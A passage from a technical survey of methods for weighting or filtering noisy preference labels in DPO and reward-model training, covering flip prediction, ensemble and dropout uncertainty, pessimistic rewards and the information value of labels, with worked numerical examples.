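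That limit assumes that flips are as common as honest labels. In practice they are rarer, so a label that contradicts the margin is weaker evidence of a flip. If 10% of labels are flips, a label that contradicts the true margin has a 15% chance of being a flip at a margin of 0.5, 45% at a margin of 2, and 94% at a margin of 5.

Finding all the flipped labels in a dataset is even harder. Luo and colleagues proved that it requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 19,852 pairs the logarithm is 9.9, and at that margin only about one person in 20,000 would prefer the other response. Few real comparisons are that clear. More data on other pairs would not help, because the judge in this argument already knows the true margin. Getting past the limit requires repeated labels on the same pair.

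### Predicting flips from features of the pair

Another approach is to estimate how error-prone a comparison is before looking at which response the annotator chose. In flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a logistic regression predicts the flip probability, ε, from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable their wording is under the model, and their scores.

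For each of these, it uses the two responses' average and absolute difference. Swapping the responses changes none of these numbers, so the question about the South African president has the same ε whether the annotator chose "Jacob Zuma" or GPT-4's answer. If annotators make more mistakes on long answers, and the model predicts preferences accurately, ε should converge to their actual error rate as data accumulate, and would then be aleatoric.

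The model's disagreement with the label comes back in through the loss, which has the same form as in reliability-weighted DPO, with w = 1 − ε. Xu and colleagues show that, compared with ordinary DPO, this multiplies a label's gradient by

(1 − 2ε)p / [ (1 − 2ε)p + ε ]

With ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.88 for a label with p = 0.95 and 0.29 for a label with p = 0.05. A correct label on the heart-valve question would still lose most of its effect if the model were wrong.

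Training the regression also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges quickly to the right coefficients if the model already predicts the true preference probabilities. But if the model predicts preferences poorly on medical questions, and medical answers tend to be long, labels on long answers will often contradict the model's predictions. The regression may attribute these contradictions to careless annotators.

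In their main test, Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback and trained a one-billion-parameter model. With 40% of labels flipped, the model ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO, against 51.9% with ordinary DPO. The set-up suited the method. Xu and colleagues first removed pairs with small score differences, which probably excluded many near-ties. They then used another logistic model to choose which labels to flip, and flipped only those it gave a probability of at least 0.8. Giving FA-DPO only the length features made the task harder, but real annotators' errors are probably less predictable than these flips.

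### Weights based on how fragile a margin is

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) weights each pair by how sensitive its margin is to a change in the model's parameters. Its method, GAPO, temporarily shifts the parameters in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives smaller weights to the pairs whose margins fall more.

The unlimited-data test doesn't clearly classify the fall in the margin under GAPO. The fall need not disappear as data accumulate, because GAPO always shifts the parameters by the same distance. But it reflects how sensitive the margin is to the parameters, not how randomly people choose. The margin can be sensitive because the pair's label is wrong or because the model has more to learn from the pair.

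To see which pairs lost weight, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs through one pass of training. By the end, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight on average than the others, so the weights contain some information about flips. However, flips made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights. Discarding those 400 pairs would remove about 120 of the sample's 400 flips, along with about 280 unflipped pairs. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weight as a noise classifier.

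### When the model starts out roughly right

These weights do not require a perfect model. If the model is already right about most pairs when the weighting begins, a strong disagreement between the model and the label is more likely to come from a bad label than from a model error.

Luo and colleagues' theory supports this reply. They prove that, in a linear model with a fixed share of flipped labels, an initial fit in the right direction leads to correct weights on clear-cut pairs as the data and the true margins grow. Random flips usually don't change that direction. In the earlier example, the flips reduced the share of labels for the better answer from 97% to 78.2%, still a large majority. In their experiments with a language model, Luo and colleagues therefore used ordinary DPO for the first 7% of updates before computing weights.

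The argument fails when flips follow a pattern. Suppose annotators usually pick a long wrong answer over a short right one. The model learns to prefer length, and the labels of the few careful annotators then look like mistakes. Luo and colleagues describe a similar case in which a minority of flipped labels pulls the initial fit in the wrong direction, and the weights computed from that fit keep it there. In simulations where 40% of labels were flipped, with the flips concentrated along an irrelevant feature, every method they tried misjudged the direction of people's preferences by nearly 60 degrees, compared with about 9 degrees when the labels were correct.

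The argument can also fail on rare topics, even if the model is right about most pairs. Luo and colleagues' theory does not cover this problem, because in their linear model the same few coefficients determine every preference, so enough comparisons of poems would also teach the model about blood thinners. That is not guaranteed for a language model. The initial phase of ordinary DPO covered 2,752 pairs, in 43 updates of 64. If 20 of the 19,852 pairs had been about heart valves, the model would have trained on about three of them before the weighting began.

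Training on other data may lead the model to agree with a label that was wrongly down-weighted, and reliability-weighted DPO then immediately restores the label's full weight. But the labels best able to correct the model have lost most of their influence, a risk that Cho and colleagues call self-confirmation in their discussion of PLC-DPO. In the example with λ = 1, the gradient factor of a correct heart-valve label fell from 0.95 to 0.006, so a hundred such labels together have less effect than one at full weight.

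## Weights computed from ensemble disagreement or predicted variance

A single reward model can give a wrong score with high confidence, but disagreement within an ensemble may expose the error. Researchers have therefore based weights, filters and penalties on the spread of an ensemble's scores, or on the variance that a single model predicts for its own score. Some of these methods aim to protect training from bad labels, but they mostly measure the reward models' epistemic uncertainty.

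### Uncertainty-Penalized DPO

DPO's gradient factor, σ(−m), is largest when the model contradicts the label. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) argued that this tends to happen with wrongly labelled pairs, and can happen with near-ties once the model has overfitted. They proposed using uncertainty scores to find such pairs so that their updates could be made smaller.

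Houliston and colleagues mention dataset statistics and extra labels from users as possible sources of uncertainty scores. For their experiments, they instead trained five reward models on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human comparisons between conversations with an AI assistant. They based each model on GPT-2, a small language model, and trained it on 90% of the 160,800 training pairs. The uncertainty u of a response is the standard deviation of the five models' scores for it.

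By the unlimited-data test, this is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Label noise affects the spread of an ensemble's predictions when data are limited. If each model estimates a preference probability from its own sample of 100 labels, the estimates will have a standard deviation of 0.05 when people are evenly split, but only 0.017 when 97% of them agree. So among pairs with equally many relevant labels, a larger spread suggests noisier labels. But a 97% preference estimated from only 10 labels has a standard deviation of 0.054, about the same as an even split estimated from 100, so the spread alone can't distinguish a noisy comparison from one with few relevant labels.

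Houliston and colleagues took their penalties from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of past data and cannot try out its guesses. The usual precaution is to replace the reward r with a cautious estimate, r − u. Repeating the DPO derivation with this lower reward gives their additive penalty:

L = −log σ( m + u_w − u_l )

Here u_w and u_l are the uncertainties of the recorded winner and loser. An uncertain winner makes the update smaller, and an uncertain loser makes it larger. If both responses are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel and the pair has the same effect as in ordinary DPO, even when that uncertainty is high.

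Such cancellation may have been common. An appendix gives the average standard deviation on the test set as 0.0391 for both chosen and rejected responses. These are standard deviations of probabilities that sum to one within each pair, so the two must be equal for every pair. If the training runs used these values, the additive penalty was always zero. Elsewhere the paper lists standard deviations of raw scores, which can differ between the two responses.

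Houliston and colleagues recognized that the uncertainties could cancel, and their main method multiplies instead of subtracting. It replaces the reward with r·e^(−u/τ), where τ controls the strength of the penalty. Deriving the DPO loss moves the factor to the other side of the equation, where it becomes larger than one:

L = −log σ( k_w r̂_w − k_l r̂_l ), with k = e^(u/τ)

Each r̂ is DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), and the two factors k_w and k_l use the uncertainties of the winner and loser.

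The penalty only sometimes reduces the gradient on uncertain pairs, though Houliston and colleagues describe this as its effect. When both responses are equally uncertain, the loss becomes −log σ(km), and the gradient factor changes from σ(−m) to kσ(−km). In the setting that worked best, they chose τ so that a response of average uncertainty had a k of 1.3.

| Margin m | Ordinary DPO, σ(−m) | Penalized, 1.3σ(−1.3m) | Change |
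|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 1.274 | +34% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 | +30% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.278 | +4% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.090 | −25% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.026 | −46% |

The penalty enlarges the update when the margin is below about 1.1 and shrinks it when the margin is higher. In DPO every margin starts at 0, because the language model starts as a copy of the reference model. So early in training, uncertain pairs get larger updates than they would without the penalty, and the increase grows with the uncertainty. A flipped label that the model strongly contradicts, with a margin of −3, gets an update about a third larger, although the method was meant to shrink the updates from mislabelled pairs.

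The penalty reduces the margin at which training would settle. If 80% of labels favor one response, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 and the penalized version at 1.07. For a pair with equal uncertainties, this has the same effect as raising β (DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model) from the 0.6 used in the experiments to 0.78.

A third version adds the two uncertainties to m, so that the loss is −log σ(m + u_w + u_l). This always shrinks the update, and shrinks it more for more uncertain pairs, so it is the closest of the three to the original aim.

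Houliston and colleagues tested all three on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. They scored the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts, and looked separately at the 50 prompts whose original responses had the highest total uncertainty. These are the average rewards at the 30% penalty strength:

| Method | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
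| Additive | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplicative | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.042 | −0.349 |

The multiplicative version did best and beat ordinary DPO at all three strengths tested. The version that always reduces updates on uncertain pairs did not beat ordinary DPO on the uncertain prompts at any strength, and its average there was −0.559 at the weakest setting. These results give little support to the idea that smaller updates on uncertain pairs caused the improvement. The multiplicative version may have benefited from its higher effective β. Applying one constant factor to every pair would have tested this, but no reported variant did.

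The scores are also weak evidence of quality, because they came from the same ensemble that supplied the uncertainties, and its accuracy on the test labels was 67%. For a test prompt asking which herbs can cure cancer, the ensemble gave 0.65 to the answer the human annotator preferred, a warning against using herbs. It gave 3.13 to a muddled list of remedies that included prescription drugs and "Lampshade", generated by a model trained with the weakest additive penalty. The standard deviations were almost the same, 0.25 and 0.27, so subtracting them would not have corrected the ranking.

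### What the mean can reveal and the spread cannot

An ensemble can help find flipped labels through its average margin rather than its disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same preference data in different random orders. For every pair in the Anthropic-HH training set, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins, where each margin is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. A mean near 0 indicates a weak preference, and a mean below 0 suggests that the label is wrong.

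One pair that the researchers classify as incorrectly labeled has a mean reward difference of −5.86 across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that mean gives the recorded label a probability of 0.3%. All ten models had trained on this label, yet they scored the rejected response higher. The researchers attribute this to correct labels being the majority, so the models learn the general pattern and tend not to fit the exceptions. Another pair has a mean of 9.16 and a standard deviation of 0.99. A weight that decreases with standard deviation would therefore be higher for the first pair, even though its label is suspect.

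For models that have not trained on the pair, the recorded label affects only the sign of the mean. The four-member ensemble from earlier gives these margins:

| Pair | Mean margin for the recorded winner | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 2.6 |
| Mislabelled | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| Mislabelled, after correcting the label | 2.6 | 0.4 |

A developer needs both the mean and the spread to tell the three cases apart, since the mean identifies only the wrong click and the spread identifies only the heart valve case. Even with both, the mean can mislead if the models share an error. If all four had learned that apixaban is a safe replacement for warfarin, the cardiologists' label would have a negative mean and a small spread, just like a flipped label.

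It also matters that the researchers averaged the margin rather than the individual scores. If one reward model scores both responses two points higher than another, each response's scores have a large spread even though the models agree on the margin. Uncertainties computed from raw scores, such as u_w and u_l, can include this harmless variation.

Houliston and colleagues proposed one further penalty that does use the mean. It is the probability, according to the ensemble, that the recorded loser is really better:

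Φ( (r̄_l − r̄_w) / √(u_w² + u_l²) )

Here r̄ is an average score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This penalty would be high for the wrong click and about one half for the other two pairs. Of the versions they proposed, it is the closest to a detector of mislabelled pairs, but their results table does not include it.

### Opposite weights for the same uncertainty

Other methods replace the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute. The developer runs one model several times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and treats the outputs as if they came from separate models.

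Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, used dropout in a method called UPO. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the ranking supplies new preference pairs for the next round of training. A third model, the estimator, predicts whether each new label is right. Wang and colleagues run it ten times with dropout and calculate B, the expected information gain. The chance of sampling pair j as reliable data is then

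P_j = (1 − B_j)^μ / Σ_k (1 − B_k)^μ

where μ > 0 sets how strongly the method favors certain pairs.

They describe this as removing noisy preference data. If the four predictions for each example pair came from four dropout runs and μ were 1, the weights before rescaling would be 1 for the tied poems, 0.995 for the mislabelled question about the South African president and 0.57 for the heart valve. The method would keep an arbitrary label and one that the predictions confidently contradict, and discount the pair on which the predictions vary most.

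The loss then mixes the given label with its reverse:

L = −[ (1 − α) log σ(βh) + α log σ(−βh) ], with α = 1 / (P + 1)

Here h is the DPO margin before multiplication by β. According to the text, a low α concentrates training on the given label. But P is a probability, so α can never fall below one half under the printed formula. With a thousand pairs, the average P is 0.001 and α is about 0.999, so the model would train almost entirely on reversed labels. The formula probably omits a rescaling step.

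After three rounds, UPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 9.1% with ordinary DPO to 13.0%. The gain can't be attributed to the weights alone, because UPO also added newly generated data and another term to the loss. Ordinary DPO on all the filtered data from the three rounds reached 12.0%.

DORM changes weights in the opposite direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, object to methods that discard ambiguous preferences instead of learning from them. Their starting weight for each example is

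w = exp( u − γq ), with q = |label − mean prediction| / (highest − lowest prediction)

Here u is the variance of the dropout predictions, called epistemic uncertainty in the paper, and γ sets how strongly disagreement with the label affects the weight. An example's weight rises with uncertainty and falls when the model's prediction contradicts the label. Because the formula for q divides by the range of the predictions, a contradiction lowers the weight less when the model is uncertain.

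DORM's reward model learns from numerical ratings, but its formula can be applied to the example pairs by treating their labels as ratings of 0 or 1. With γ = 1, the heart-valve pair would have a weight of 0.69. The mislabelled pair's weight would be almost zero, since its q is 18.5. The poems would also lose nearly all their weight, because the predictions hardly vary and either label is far from their mean. This ranking separates the three cases much better than UPO's, but it still depends on the dropout runs disagreeing about the heart valve.

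Zhang and colleagues assigned weights to whole datasets to save computation, so their experiments provide less evidence about individual pairs than the formula suggests. They used five datasets, some with human ratings and others with synthetic data. In a second stage, they adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on about 3,500 trusted validation examples, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values.

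The starting weights alone raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 85.3% to 86.4%. The second stage alone reached 89.1%, and the two together reached 90.2%. So most of the improvement came from the second stage's trusted examples. The uncertainty formula added about one point with or without them, but these averages don't show whether raising the weight of a particular uncertain pair helps.

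### One number for both kinds of uncertainty

Lou and colleagues named the two kinds separately in their uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) and its three-member ensemble, but they used either one for the same purpose. Their "aleatoric" measure adds up the predicted variances for several rated qualities, such as helpfulness. Their "epistemic" measure is the largest gap between any two members' rewards:

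u₁ = max over i, j of ( r_i − r_j )

They also tried using the largest variance predicted by any ensemble member to measure both kinds of uncertainty. They argued that developers can filter out data with high uncertainty of either kind, since either makes a score unreliable.

Lou and colleagues found that the variance predicted by a single model, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, was much larger on numerical calculations than on familiar data. They used calculations to stand in for unfamiliar material because language models are weak at them. They attribute the larger variance to a lack of knowledge and recommend using it to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is not a clean measure of how much people disagree. In their training experiments, the reward model, not people, labeled the pairs they filtered.

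Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, combined both kinds in one score. Their model, PURM, also gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, but learns it from ordinary preference pairs. The overlap between two responses' distributions is

BC = √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / ( 4(σ₁² + σ₂²) ) )

The overlap between two responses' distributions is 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses.

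To test for aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels. The average overlap rose as the share approached one half, where the labels contain no information, and fell beyond that as the model learned the reversed preference. To test for epistemic uncertainty, they gave the model mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, and the overlap rose again. They present this as success on both kinds of uncertainty, but a developer who sees a high overlap can't tell whether to discount the labels or collect more of them.

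The score also depends on the distance between the two responses' means. If both responses have a σ of 1, the overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.32 when they are 3 apart. A response of average quality will therefore tend to look more uncertain than an unusually good or bad one with the same σ.

The standard deviation across an ordinary ensemble of five Bradley–Terry reward models did not follow the rise and fall in label noise, which is further evidence against using it to find bad labels. It also hardly rose on the unfamiliar subjects, so in this test it was a poor guide to both kinds of uncertainty.

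Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measured the two sources separately and then merged them. The method scores an action in a simulated environment as

J = μ / ( 1 + λ( ασ_m + βσ_h ) )

Here μ is the average estimate of the action's value, σ_m is the disagreement among several such estimates and σ_h is the disagreement among annotators. The constant λ sets the overall penalty, while α and β set the share of each source. Singha gave both sources a coefficient of 0.5, so equal amounts of model and annotator disagreement lower the score equally.

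In a small grid world with a tempting but harmful "trap" square, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode by the end of training. Discounting by model disagreement alone reduced this to 4, annotator disagreement alone to 9, and both together to about 0, so the two signals evidently contained different information. But Singha simulated the three annotators, programming one to overvalue traps slightly and another to rate them erratically, so their disagreement directly identified the squares to avoid. The method also adjusts an agent's choice of action rather than weighting preference pairs.

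### Distrusting a model's own scores

Merging the two kinds of uncertainty can be reasonable when an agent is choosing what to do, because the agent can then be pessimistic about options with uncertain scores. The argument for pessimism is strongest when a developer trains a language model to maximize a reward model's score. Such training searches for highly rated responses, including any that the reward model overrates by mistake. If a thousand responses are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be overrated by about 0.32. A search for high scores therefore tends to favor responses whose scores are most uncertain, and lowering those scores counteracts this.

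Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the correction should be. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. The cautious reward is then

r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

where E is the average over plausible rewards. They give β the same value as the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

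r̃ = μ − σ² / (2β)

With β = 0.5, a response with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a cautious reward of 1.5. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a cautious reward of 1.96, so the safer response ranks higher. As β grows, the cautious reward approaches the ensemble's average score, and as β shrinks, it approaches the ensemble's lowest score.

Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance helps only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. They also derive the same formula with a plus sign from a Bayesian argument, in which uncertainty makes a response more attractive. Pessimism is therefore a decision to guard against the worst case because training exploits errors, and it does not follow from uncertainty alone.

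Experiments give some support to penalizing uncertain rewards. Sun and colleagues subtracted ten times PURM's overlap score from the reward while training a language model. The model's win rate against GPT-4o peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps for an ordinary reward model. Results with ensembles were mixed. Taking the lowest of five scores gave a peak of 50.3%. Subtracting half the variance gave a peak of 47.8%, lower than with the ordinary reward model, although performance kept improving for longer.

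### Why a human label is different

The argument does not apply to a pair that a person has already labelled. The reward model didn't choose the winner, so an error in its scores cannot have produced the label. Training also hasn't searched through thousands of possible labels for one that the reward model overrates. If cardiologists say that switching to apixaban is unsafe, disagreement among reward models trained on poems and computer code has no bearing on whether the cardiologists are right.

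Uncertainty-Penalized DPO applies an ensemble's uncertainty to a reward that the ensemble didn't produce. Subtracting the uncertainty u from the reward r makes sense when r is a reward model's estimate and u is its likely error, but DPO learns its reward from the human labels. Suppose that 97% of labels correctly favor one answer, which implies a reward margin of 3.5. If the ensemble's uncertainty is one unit higher for that answer than for the other, the additive version settles at a margin of 2.5, equivalent to 92%, so the penalty moves the model away from a preference that the labels recorded accurately.

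Caution also has different consequences in weighting pairs than in choosing responses. A language model that avoids an uncertain response loses little if it has a good, well-understood alternative, but giving a labelled pair little weight discounts evidence that could have reduced the uncertainty.

Houliston and colleagues identify a real problem that pessimism might help with. DPO can keep lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already very improbable, and this may raise the probability of other text that nobody has judged. Keeping margins small limits this effect. But that is a reason to restrain DPO in general, for example with a larger β, and not a reason to restrain it more on the labelled pairs where reward models disagree.

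### Labels made by the reward model

Pessimism applies much better when the reward model made the label itself. The recorded winner is then the response with the higher estimated score, so uncertainty about the margin is uncertainty about the label. If the estimated margin is 1 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that the label is wrong is about 2%. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 31%. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses makes matters worse, since it favors overrated winners and underrated losers.

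Lou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In each round, a language model wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and URM ranked them to make new pairs for DPO. Training on all the pairs made the language model worse. Training on only the half with lower uncertainty produced a better language model than using the reward model recommended for that set-up, which its developers had trained to suit the starting language model.

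UPO also uses labels made by a reward model, so its preference for pairs with low estimated uncertainty is more defensible than its description as noise removal suggests. The estimated uncertainty is an imperfect measure of the labels' reliability because it comes from a different model than the labels do. Both models learned from the same original preference data, so they may be unreliable on the same subjects, but one can also be confident where the other is uncertain.

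A small spread is not enough reason to trust a preference label fully, even when the margin and the spread come from the same model. If a reward model estimates the margin between two poems precisely at 0.01, a label that declares one the winner still overstates the difference. The chance that a label is wrong depends on the size of the margin relative to its uncertainty, and a near-tie should get a weak label whichever poem it favors. Discarding uncertain pairs also does nothing to reduce the reward model's uncertainty, whereas an expert's label could.

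## Why a pair that divides the models can teach the most

A developer can calculate in advance how much a cardiologist's label on the heart-valve question is likely to teach the reward models. *RewardUQ* describes some methods that use estimates of reward uncertainty to penalize or filter uncertain samples, and others that use the same estimates to send those samples to annotators first, because their labels are the most informative. If that reasoning is right, a developer who gives labelled pairs less weight when the models disagree is discounting the most useful labels in the dataset.

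### The expected value of a label

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the average reduction in uncertainty that it brings. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, applied this idea to choosing which comparisons to label. If θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the label and H for entropy, the expected information gain is

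H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | y) ]

This is hard to compute directly, because it requires updating the model for every possible label of every candidate pair. But the label carries exactly as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label, so the same quantity equals

H(y) − E_θ[ H(y | θ) ]

That is the epistemic term from the entropy split.

Both calculations give the same result for the four-member ensemble. Suppose each model is equally likely to be the correct one, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The models gave the cautious answer on apixaban probabilities of 0.05, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90. If a label favors that answer, Bayes' rule changes their chances of being correct to 0.025, 0.475, 0.05 and 0.45. The entropy of these chances is 0.955 nats, so the label removes 0.431 nats, which equals the epistemic term. The opposite label would remove the same amount.

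The two models that favor the cautious answer now have a combined chance of 92.5%, up from 50%. A label on the poems would leave all four models at 25%, because every model gave that label the same probability. On the question about the South African president, the expected gain is only 0.005 nats.

A weight that falls as the expected information gain rises therefore ranks pairs in reverse order of how informative their labels are likely to be. UPO's sampling rule ranks pairs this way, and weights that fall as the standard deviation of the predictions rises produce a similar ranking.

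Down-weighting such a pair can lose much of its information. Giving the heart-valve label a weight of 0.2 means raising the probability each model assigns to that label to the power 0.2 before applying Bayes' rule. The combined probability of the two cautious models then rises only to 62.5%, and the entropy falls by 0.033 nats instead of the 0.431 nats it would fall at full weight.

Total uncertainty would be a poor substitute for the epistemic term. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing points by total entropy performed poorly there because total entropy does not separate uncertainty due to label noise from the model's epistemic uncertainty. Even expected information gain can fail when a developer chooses many points to label at once. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive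 Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD, a popular batch version, can confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Twenty pairs against a thousand

Suppose that a reward model is linear in two independent features, the quality of verse and caution in medical advice, and has to learn one coefficient for each. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information that a pair carries about such coefficients under the Bradley–Terry model. When the two responses differ on only one feature, the pair adds

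p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

to the precision of that coefficient, where precision is one divided by the variance. The prior, which represents what the developer assumes before seeing any labels, also contributes. Here it has a precision of 1 for each coefficient.

The dataset has 1,000 pairs of poems and 20 pairs of medical answers. For simplicity, we assume that the responses in each pair differ by one unit on the relevant feature and that every pair is a near-tie, so each pair adds 0.25.

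| Treatment | Variance, verse coefficient | Variance, medical coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair at full weight | 1/251 = 0.0040 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| The 20 medical pairs weighted at 0.2 | 1/251 = 0.0040 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 20 pairs of poems dropped | 1/246 = 0.0041 | 1/6 = 0.167 |

Dropping 20 pairs of poems changes almost nothing, while down-weighting the 20 medical pairs triples the variance of the medical coefficient. Down-weighting also moves the estimate closer to zero, because the labels count for less relative to the prior, which pulls the coefficient towards zero. At full weight the estimate is five-sixths of the value that best fits the labels, but at a weight of 0.2 it is only half.

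The variance of 0.5 overstates the damage because it treats the weights as counts, as if the developer had 4 medical labels instead of 20. The 20 labels are as accurate as before. If true coefficients vary around zero as the prior assumes, the halved estimate has an average squared error of 0.30, which is still nearly twice the error at full weight. Of the 0.30, 0.25 comes from the pull towards zero and 0.05 from randomness in the labels.

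A new label on a medical pair would also be far more informative than one on a poetry pair. With every pair at full weight, its expected information gain is about 0.02 nats, roughly 40 times that of the poetry label. Both labels would be equally random because both pairs are near-ties, so the difference comes entirely from the model's greater uncertainty about medicine.

### The feedback loop

Down-weighting pairs can make the models more uncertain about them. If the developer then recomputes the weights from the new models, those pairs lose even more weight.

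Suppose the weight is 0.2^(6v), where v is the variance of the relevant coefficient. At the start this gives 0.96 for the poems and 0.2 for the medical pairs.

| Round | Variance of the medical coefficient | New weight | Variance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

After three rounds, the variance is back to its value before training, as if the developer had never collected the medical labels. The poems' weight stays at 0.96.

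More data would normally remove the models' disagreement about medicine, but the weighting can prevent this if the data arrives too late. If another 180 medical pairs arrive after the third round, the rule gives all 200 a weight below 0.0001, and together they add only about 0.003 to the precision. If the developer had started with all 200 and an unweighted model, the weight would have settled at 0.79.

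The collapse depends on how steeply the weight falls as the variance rises. With a weight of 1 / (1 + 24v), which also starts at 0.2, the medical pairs would settle at a weight of about 0.05 and a variance of 0.80. A developer can avoid the loop by always computing disagreement from models trained on unweighted pairs. Uncertainty-Penalized DPO has no such loop, because Houliston and colleagues trained their five reward models once, before applying any penalty.

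### What label noise does justify

Noise in the labels is a better reason for a low weight, and its cost can be derived from the flip rate. Suppose that each label has a probability e of being flipped, whatever the pair. With a true margin of d, the recorded label favors the first response with probability

q = e + (1 − 2e) σ(d)

The information that a yes/no label carries about the margin is the squared slope of q divided by the variance of the label:

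information = (1 − 2e)² σ′(d)² / ( q(1 − q) )

*CoAct* (2026) derives the same expression for DPO. Without flips, the expression reduces to σ′(d), which is the p(1 − p) in Shen and colleagues' formula.

| True margin | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Share left at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 0.060 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 19% |
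| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 9% |

Near-ties carry the most information at every flip rate. Shen and colleagues liken a pair with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player. The result of a close match is harder to predict, so it reveals more about the players' relative strength.

Flips also do proportionally more damage to clear pairs. At a margin of 3, only about 5% of honest labels favor the less popular response, and their rarity is the evidence that the margin is large. Flipping 20% of labels raises that share to 23%, and most of those labels are flips. At an exact tie, the labels are already split evenly, so flips add no randomness and only weaken the connection between the margin and the label.

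Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, make a related point about disagreement among experts. If experts choose each answer as often as it is correct, their labels carry as much statistical information as the correct answers would. Several sets of such labels can be more informative than one set of correct answers.

The 0.25 in the table measures how well a label can test a margin, but the expected information gain also depends on whether the margin is in doubt. The gain for the tied poems is zero because all four models already agree that the poems are equally good. A near-tie on which the models disagreed would be well worth labelling. This assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and that people are not evenly split merely because they overlook an important difference.

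A better loss function can't recover the information lost when labels are flipped. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) explains that noise reduces the information in each label before any correction. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyses training with a known flip rate, e. There, the term that determines how tightly the labels constrain the parameters is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a flip rate of 20% reduces it to 60% of its noise-free value.

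A developer who knows that some labels are noisier than others therefore has a good reason to give the noisier ones less weight. The reason is their higher flip rate, which disagreement among the models does not measure.

### Information that the finished model never uses

A label can be very informative about questions no user will ever ask. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. A flexible model only has to make predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but its training data come from inputs M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information about the model's parameters grows without limit, while the information about the predictions that matter falls to zero.

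They also found this problem in practice. When they used expected information gain to choose which inputs to label from pools of 100 to 100,000, accuracy got worse as the pool grew, because larger pools contained more obscure inputs. They recommend instead measuring how much a label would reduce uncertainty about predictions on typical inputs.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derived a similar correction for DPO. They proved that, with enough labels, the trained language model's shortfall from the best possible one is proportional, within constant factors, to

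tr( I Σ⁻¹ ) / n

Here n is the number of labels, Σ describes how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in which the parameters can change, and I describes how much such a change affects the language model's behavior. Poor coverage matters only in directions that affect what the language model writes.

In the two-feature example, suppose users ask about medicine as often as it appears in the training data, about 2% of the time. Weighting each coefficient's error by how often it matters gives a total of 0.0072, and medicine accounts for 46% of this. Down-weighting the medical pairs to 0.2 raises the total to 0.0098, an increase of 36%. If no user ever asked about medicine, the increase would be zero.

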